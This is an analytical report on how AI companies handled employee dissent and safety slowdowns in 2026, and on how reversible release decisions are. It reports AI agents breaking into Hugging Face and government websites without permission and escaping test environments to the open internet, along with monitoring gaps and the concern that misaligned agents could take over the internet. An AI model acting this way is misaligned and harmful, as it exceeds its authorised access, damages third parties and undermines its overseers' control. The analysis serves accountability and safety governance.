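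Neither resignation visibly changed a decision, though Hitzig did make a claim that others can check later. Sharma's letter made no specific request, so Anthropic could hardly have responded to it. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two weeks after the letter, but no public evidence connects the two events.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees privately emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI added no security measures in response, the employees told *The New York Times*, whose report DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. A spokesperson said OpenAI took all such concerns seriously but needed to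 improve its security faster.

This is the clearest case of an objection that a company should have acted on. The employees identified a gap and told people with the power to close it before the harm occurred. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This result probably overstates the monitors' effectiveness somewhat, because OpenAI built them after learning how the attack worked. It is still good evidence that better monitoring could have given staff time to intervene.

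### A petition and a resignation, summer 2026

In July, after the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" and did not ask their own employers to stop alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of employees at the leading companies.

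Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. That made signing safer and gave the petition more weight in Washington, but it also makes the petition weak evidence of dissent, since management could support it without changing any release. The petition also didn't start the discussion among executives, since Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause. It did popularise the word "pacing", which politicians and executives soon adopted.

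Jacob Coxon had a much larger effect by leaving. He had trained models at OpenAI for about three years before moving to Anthropic that summer. On September 8 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

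Several colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger also stressed that current models posed a relatively low risk and that he feared future systems able to improve themselves. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that concern tends to rise with seniority, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. One employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon "took the group chat public".

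Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon answered that he had decided alone and only then asked friends and safety advocates for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets.

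Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's posts. According to The Irish Times, the coalition aimed to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin urged people who stayed at AI companies to think about how to use their leverage. No company is publicly known to have changed a decision because of the coalition.

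Coxon changed the public debate. Senators from both sides called for action within days, and he was due to testify before New York's city council a month later at the request of its speaker, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Amodei called for slower development four days after Coxon resigned, and rival executives agreed. The timing suggests that Coxon influenced when they spoke, but he is less likely to have changed their views, because Altman had been talking about pacing AI since July.

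### Three dismissals and another resignation, autumn 2026

On October 1 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The investigation reportedly began after a September article said that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

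Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR.

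The three say OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the text of his post. Balesni says OpenAI complained on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

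According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI says the three fired researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. In a longer statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said it tolerates good-faith mistakes but had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in public.

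The public evidence does not show who is right. In the researchers' favour, they had fought inside the company to keep its models' reasoning visible, and they say they never received written reasons for their dismissal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion, though he says it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. In OpenAI's favour, other employees had signed the petition or publicly called for a slowdown, and none is known to have lost their job for it. The company's January policy also lists unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what someone disclosed, but many people use them for privacy.

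Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

In a letter to the board's safety committee, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and support open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In November METR and three other organisations began their assessments, so the feared break with METR did not happen. But Altman had announced wider access for outside evaluators in September, before the dismissals, so the letter did not create the commitment, though it may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

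The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, cautious employees will probably avoid contacts that OpenAI would have allowed. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

Later that autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He criticized a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about fixing problems as they arise and described a company rushing from one launch to the next. He called for new science to make models' choices safer before anyone builds much more capable ones, and for AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI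 replied that it was expanding outside evaluation and did hold models back when necessary. Robinson's departure produced no visible change in policy, and his complaint about culture is hard to test.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

One of the best-studied failures of internal dissent took place at NASA. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and that night's forecast was well below freezing.

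NASA managers strongly criticized the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

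That reversal of the burden of proof can change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the data suggest a 5% chance of disaster. The launch goes ahead if objectors must show that disaster is more likely than not, but not if supporters must show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's executives put the two employees who warned about monitoring in much the same position as Boisjoly, because the tests would continue unless someone gave a strong enough reason to slow them.

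The engineers also had little time to make their case. They showed NASA the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and the damage seemed unrelated to temperature. Nobody that evening had added the undamaged flights, which would have strengthened the case for a delay. The presidential commission that investigated the accident did add them, and found that all four launches below 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

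In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings because of a "normalization of deviance", rather than because managers knowingly broke the rules. Staff first saw damage in 1981, on a joint whose design allowed for none. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When the shuttle returned safely, that judgement became a precedent. Later damage looked normal because it resembled damage they had already accepted, and each step seemed reasonable to the people who took it.

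OpenAI had a warning sign of this kind in late May 2026, when an internal team noticed that models under test had found a way to reach the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The break-in followed in July, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded faster to early signals. People can start to assume that escapes are harmless after seeing one do no harm, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's staff had come to regard such escapes as normal or were simply too busy.

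### Formal dissent and sincere dissent

NASA created a formal route for dissent after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. An employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. If the employee files a dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the employee can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Safety specialists also have a reporting line separate from that of the managers responsible for schedules and budgets.

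The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for employees who disagree with it. An employee whose approval a document needs can refuse to give it, and the person who signs the document then receives the employee's reasons along with it. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel then reviews the opinion, with at least one member drawn from a list the employee proposes, and the employee can appeal the result. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, filed one arguing that the plant did not meet its earthquake requirements. The agency rejected his view and then his appeal, but the public can read the arguments on both sides.

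Both agencies' procedures require someone above the original decision-maker to answer the dissenter's argument, though they don't guarantee that the dissenter will win or feel safe. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Compliance team may close a safety concern by finding that suitable people made the decision.

Companies sometimes try to get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to argue the other side. Experiments suggest that such a devil's advocate helps, but less than someone who sincerely disagrees. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues (2002) studied 201 managers and employees in groups of three. The groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Genuine disagreement among members reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any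 of the three kinds of devil's advocate they tested.

Sincere dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In a later experiment with 135 groups of three, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave each member only part of the information needed to choose the best job candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite rarely chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did significantly better, even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate.

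People also dissent more readily when they are not alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with a unanimous majority 36.8% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. The AI workers who spoke out in the days after Coxon's posts fit this pattern.

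These experiments used short tasks among strangers, and no participant risked a career or valuable shares. The difference between real and assigned dissent could be smaller in a company where the devil's advocate is an expert with time to prepare. Still, a company that dismisses its sincere critics and appoints a devil's advocate in their place is probably worse off.

### Why companies cannot simply defer to objectors

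Objectors are often wrong, and the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved to be a false alarm. But objections are worth investigating even if most prove mistaken, as long as the investigation is quick. Suppose a company makes 100 release decisions, of which 2 are dangerous, and staff object to both of those and to 10 of the safe ones. Only one objection in six is correct. If every objection cancelled a release, the company would lose ten safe models to stop two dangerous ones. If each objection instead led to a week of tests that reliably told them apart, the company would add twelve weeks of testing across all 100 releases.

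Leaked details of how a model works may help a competitor with weaker safeguards catch up. Anthropic gives METR staff access much like an employee's but does not let them see model designs. A company that fears leaks may also tell fewer employees about a model, which leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. But outsiders would not know about the emails that OpenAI's executives set aside if employees had not spoken without permission.

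Resignations also leave fewer cautious people inside the company to influence its decisions. By August 2024, only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to Kokotajlo's estimate in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described the departures as people individually giving up. Their successors may be just as careful, but a company that repeatedly loses its most worried staff will tend to become more comfortable with risk. Some of those who leave stay in the industry, such as Leike, who went on to do safety research at Anthropic.

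Coxon's resignation shows that one person can achieve more by leaving than by staying. But it is a poor model for others because most resignations get little attention and the next will be less surprising.

### What a working procedure needs

A useful procedure would let employees report broken rules and also argue that a release is too dangerous even though it is lawful and complies with company policy. The argument must reach a person or group that can stop the release and does not report to the executive in charge of it, such as OpenAI's board safety committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, early enough to affect the decision. For the most dangerous models, a serious objection could delay the launch for a fixed period, perhaps a week, while the people who want to go ahead answer it in writing.

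NASA's joint statement of facts is worth copying because it gives both sides the same evidence and makes them identify exactly where they disagree. Objectors also need data and time to analyse it, because otherwise a couple of worried employees are at a disadvantage against a team whose job is to ship the model.

Companies that invite outside evaluators should write down which subjects employees may discuss with them and through which channels. Written rules could have prevented much of the argument over OpenAI's dismissals, or at least made it easier to resolve. They would also protect secrets better than a vague rule, because employees would know what they must not say.

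A company must still be able to fire employees who raise concerns. But if an employee has raised one recently, someone independent of management could first check the evidence and compare the punishment with what others received for similar conduct. The employee should then get the reasons in writing.

Finally, companies need to check old objections against what later happened. OpenAI could find out who read the two employees' emails, what those readers knew and why they judged speed more important, and report this to its board. A company that did this every year would learn whose warnings had been accurate and which managers tended to dismiss them.

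## Reversing a decision once it has been taken

Companies often learn the best reasons to refuse a risk after they have accepted it. Anthropic found in 2026 that its biological filters had not been running on its contractors' platforms, and OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in how its agents would behave without close enough monitoring. Such a discovery helps only if the company can still reverse its decision and its leaders are willing to.

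### How far each decision can be undone

| Decision | How the company can reverse it | What it cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Stop the run and delete the model | Computing time, and any damage the model did while training |
| Internal deployment | Cut off employees' access | Code and training data that the model has already altered |
| Releasing a hosted model, after a few days | Switch users back to the previous version | Harm already done |
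| Releasing a hosted model, after a year | Withdraw it, usually with notice | Products and habits that people have built around it; rivals' models trained on its answers |
| Publishing open weights | It cannot | Every copy |

A hosted model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can switch it off. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update with the previous version. The update was only a few days old, and hardly anyone depended on it yet. Withdrawing a model after a year does some harm too, because by then businesses have written software around its quirks and people have arranged their work around it.

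Internal deployment is harder to reverse than it looks. Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. If Anthropic stopped using a model it no longer trusted, any flaws the model had put into that code would still be there, and someone would have to find them.

A company cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies.

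#### GPT-4o's removal and return

Users can strongly resist a late withdrawal, as OpenAI found when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. That day it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, fifteen months after launching it. Some users had built their work around the older model. Others had come to think of it as a friend and wrote about losing it as they might about a death. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and he soon admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

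OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because of a safety finding, and it might have kept to its decision if it had thought lives were at stake. But people were attached to GPT-4o largely because it was warm and agreeable, and too much of that quality had made the April update dangerous, so the users whom such a model harms most may be the ones who try hardest to keep it.

Advance notice made the second removal easier. But a company cannot wait two weeks to withdraw a model that attackers are using to break into hospitals, so for dangers of that kind it needs a replacement ready before it releases the model.

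### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between developing a wild area and preserving it. People who preserve a canyon can still dam it later, but they can't get it back once they have dammed it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected gains and losses of building now, leaves out this difference. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more by waiting, building now needs a larger expected net benefit to be justified, even if they don't mind taking risks. The benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more is called option value.

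Suppose that releasing a model gains society 10 if the model is safe and loses 60 if it is unsafe, and that there is a 10% chance it is unsafe. A test that costs 2, including the cost of the delay, would settle the question. The company can release now or test first:

release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

test first: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Leaders who compare releasing the model with abandoning it will release it, because 3 is more than zero. This would be a mistake, because they could get 7 by waiting. The test would be worth buying at any price below 6.

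Now suppose that the company can withdraw the model as soon as trouble appears, which caps the loss at 10:

release now, withdraw if unsafe: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

Because the company can still change its decision after release, releasing immediately is now better than waiting. The company has less reason to test beforehand, and the same test is worth at most 1. For open weights the loss stays at 60, so developers that publish them have the most to gain from testing first.

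The figure of 8 assumes that the company will withdraw the model in time. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the value of releasing now falls to 5.5, and testing first is better. With these numbers, skipping the test is justified only if the company is at least 80% sure it will withdraw the model in time. Leaders who defend a quick release by saying they can always withdraw the model should be asked how sure they are, and the return of GPT-4o is a reason for them not to be too confident.

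Real tests are also imperfect. If the test misses half of the unsafe models, testing first is worth 4, still slightly better than an irreversible release.

There are two good objections to relying on option value. Waiting can cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a faster cure would have saved. These losses count against testing first, and if the total loss from testing exceeds 6, the company should not wait. Waiting may also teach the company nothing. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive in the meantime, but some faults appear only when many people use a model, as sycophancy did. In such cases a small, reversible release may be the best test.

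### Why companies keep going

Leaders who are free to withdraw a model or stop a training run may still face strong pressure not to.

**Spending commitments.** Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Fortune*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, though Anthropic is growing so fast that this comparison overstates the burden.

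Fixed costs are a reason to go ahead with a dangerous model only because the company needs revenue to pay them and expects much of that revenue to come from better models. The company can afford a short pause, because it can use the same computers to serve existing customers or do safety research. A pause of several years might bankrupt it, and many people outside the company would lose money too. In July, Axios put the share of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%, and reported that a record third of American wealth was in those same shares.

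**Rivals a few months behind.** In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes that Anthropic's leaders see an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, the 20% chance of disaster is a reason to want everyone to slow down, but a company that stops by itself only lowers the chance of a good outcome to 60%.

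The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the assumption that other companies would carry on if one stopped. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving argues that one company's stopping makes it easier for others to stop, and that by August the danger had become great enough to make stopping the rational choice. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if all the companies slowed down. On Dearnaley's figures, stopping alone is then the better bet if there is more than about a 57% chance that the others follow. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving at the time but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

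Dearnaley's figures also contain a judgement that is very easy to get wrong. Each company's leaders are likely to think the world is safer in their hands, and if they all believe it, they will all keep going.

American antitrust law may make it hard for AI companies to slow down together. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. He proposes that the participating companies share safety practices, pay for independent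 checks and run a procedure for joint delays.

Antitrust law helps explain why AI companies have not paused jointly, but not why each one keeps going, because it does not stop a company from pausing alone. It is also not the only obstacle to a joint pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that a voluntary pause with rivals was possible but that consensus might be hard to reach.

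#### Escalation of commitment

People also tend to put more into a failing course of action because they were the ones who chose it. This is called escalation of commitment.

The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research, and the other half learned that somebody else had chosen. Staw then gave them later results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to split a further $20 million between the two.

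Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups each averaged between $8 million and $10 million. Students spent more when they had a failure of their own to justify, but not when their own choice had succeeded or someone else's had failed.

Later work supports the general finding. Jijie Wang and Mark Keil (2007) pooled 20 experiments in which people decided whether to continue a project after spending different amounts on it. They found that these sunk costs had a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. An effect is conventionally called large if the average person in one group scores higher than about 79% of people in the other.

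Most of these experiments used imaginary money. But Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) found something similar in the records of 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers had no reason to defend their predecessors' loans.

Escalation differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where people had stopped seeing the damage as a failure. Someone who escalates sees the failure and hopes that more effort will fix it, which it sometimes does. But an AI company's chief executive often approves a model and then decides whether to withdraw it, which puts the executive in the same position as the students who gave $13 million. The bank study suggests that someone else should make the second decision.

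### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work, and the heads of several companies called for the whole industry to do the same.

#### OpenAI's two pauses

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI carried out its training pause after the July break-in. OpenAI first halted all work on its research computers in which its most capable models could run code or use internet-connected tools. It then set up a narrower, safer way to run code and let workloads resume one at a time, after staff had assessed each. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to secure systems first, and as of August 18 it had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads.

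OpenAI therefore made many small pauses, which was more practical than a complete halt but hard for outsiders to follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a post in which the company described a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". The company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its usual speed, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian account of a report in *The Guardian*. Mia Glaese, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, said things were still very far from normal.

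A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they stop development and reminding them of their own past statements. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it had strong enough safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, it tightened its controls and kept working under them. That fits the promise if the controls were good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

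The slowdown did not delay GPT-6 Astra itself for long. OpenAI had launched it by September 11, five weeks after finding that it might have Critical ability. Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Withdrawing the model at that point would have disappointed many customers.

OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after several more breaches, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* (in Turkish). One breach involved the model that reached a public chatbot during training, which led to a leak of users' images. In another, agents got into government websites without permission. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, and cited it as an example of a safety decision it had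 to make without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, in Greek).

At the end of November it was still unclear whether that pause was over. If OpenAI had published what it needed to fix before resuming, outsiders could at least have asked whether the company had made those fixes.

#### The September calls

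Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had thought earlier proposals to slow down made little sense, because in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared using them to study the dangers of later models with using bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of such research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

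He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which worried him even though it did little damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, misaligned to the same degree, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

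According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon afterwards. But Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Slowing down would depend on agreements between companies and then between countries. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

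The companies gave up little at the time by making these calls. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was consistent with his proposal, since he wanted companies to move together, but this also means the essay alone is little evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

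#### Anthropic's delay

That autumn, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said on November 30 that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had yet reached. It wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights against theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

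In that time, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capabilities research (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

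Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The aim is to give people time to examine a new model before Anthropic uses it to develop its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and presents Anthropic's two weeks as an experiment.

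Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development. He believes that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, says it does not explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This gap is serious because a promise to stop if one's view changes means little unless some evidence would change that view, and escalation of commitment makes leaders slow to see such evidence.

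#### Whether anyone can check it

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date of pretraining and the actual one, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Outsiders must also rely on Anthropic's account of the 14 days, since the company draws the line between capabilities research and safety research and has not said that it will publish a log of what each new model works on. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was due to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

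There is some evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A company can be sued for making a false statement in a prospectus, so even the sceptical engineer accepts that something in the schedule changed. Employees would also know if the delay was a sham, and in 2026 they were willing to speak up.

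The filing is evidence of a delay but not of its length or purpose, and METR could help establish both. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and METR's staff already had access to Anthropic's internal data. They could confirm the planned date from old documents, report the actual date, and check a sample of the jobs that a new model ran in its first 14 days.

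#### How much time it buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development with a quantitative model. The group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low.

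The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model and did not stop research and development. Staff can keep improving methods and existing models during the delay, and later training benefits from what they learn. The forecasters think the waiting period could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
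|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 and for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges, from a model of events that have never happened. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any one figure.

If the forecasters are roughly right, the six-week delay did less good than Amodei suggested, but it also set Anthropic back less. A delay that hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive probably doesn't use up much of Anthropic's lead either, so the company could accept a longer one. The delay may still have made the next model safer, because Anthropic fixed 18,000 security issues before that model existed and could be stolen.

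Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because they had known about it since October and index funds had to buy the shares that day. Still, the delay did not put investors off, which is some reassurance for a board that is afraid to slow down because of the share price.

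Lifland's group does not think anything on this scale is enough. It expects getting the risk very low to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. It would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, it would want research to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and the events of 2026 did not settle that.

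All these measures slowed future work. Neither company responded to what it learned over the summer by withdrawing a model already on sale. A future model is by far the easiest thing to delay because it has no users to protest and earns nothing yet.

### Practices that keep a decision open

Since reversing a decision gets harder with time, a company has to prepare for it before the release.

A company that releases a model in stages can stop at any stage, when fewer people depend on the model than would after a full launch. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages.

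How much a staged release helps depends on the danger. A fault like sycophancy does harm roughly in proportion to the number of users, so releasing to 1% of them limits the harm to about 1% of what a full release would cause, and may still reveal the problem. But someone trying to build a weapon needs only one account, so for that danger the company must focus more on who gets access than on how many people do. The company also has to look for problems at each stage, or it will learn no more than it would from a fast release.

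To be able to go back a stage, the company must keep the previous model running, or ready to run, and write customer contracts that let it restrict access quickly. Keeping the previous model available ties up computers the company could use for something else. In the earlier example, being certain that it could withdraw the new model would be worth up to 5 to the company, compared with releasing at once with no way back.

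An approval with no end date continues until somebody argues for withdrawing it, and that person will have to challenge the executives who approved the model and justify taking it away from customers and losing the revenue. If the approval has an expiry date, the people who want to keep the model on sale must make their case again when that date arrives.

Drug regulators have tried both expiring and open-ended approvals. The European Union approves some medicines on incomplete evidence for one year at a time, and the approval lapses unless regulators renew it. In the United States, early approvals based on weaker evidence have no such expiry date. In 2019, a large trial found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, did not work. Its maker resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

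An AI company could approve each of its most capable models for six months at a time. If nobody renewed an approval, access could shrink to vetted customers, which would be less disruptive than shutting the model off. Renewals may well become a formality if most models pass, and customers will not like building on a model they might lose access to. Both problems would be smaller if the company announced the expiry dates in advance and used expiring approvals only for models that cross its highest capability thresholds.

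When a company approves a model, it can also record the conditions that would void the approval. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes a first step towards this by requiring a record of what would invalidate the reasons for accepting a risk. People who have just approved a model must therefore consider how they could be wrong before they have had to defend the decision.

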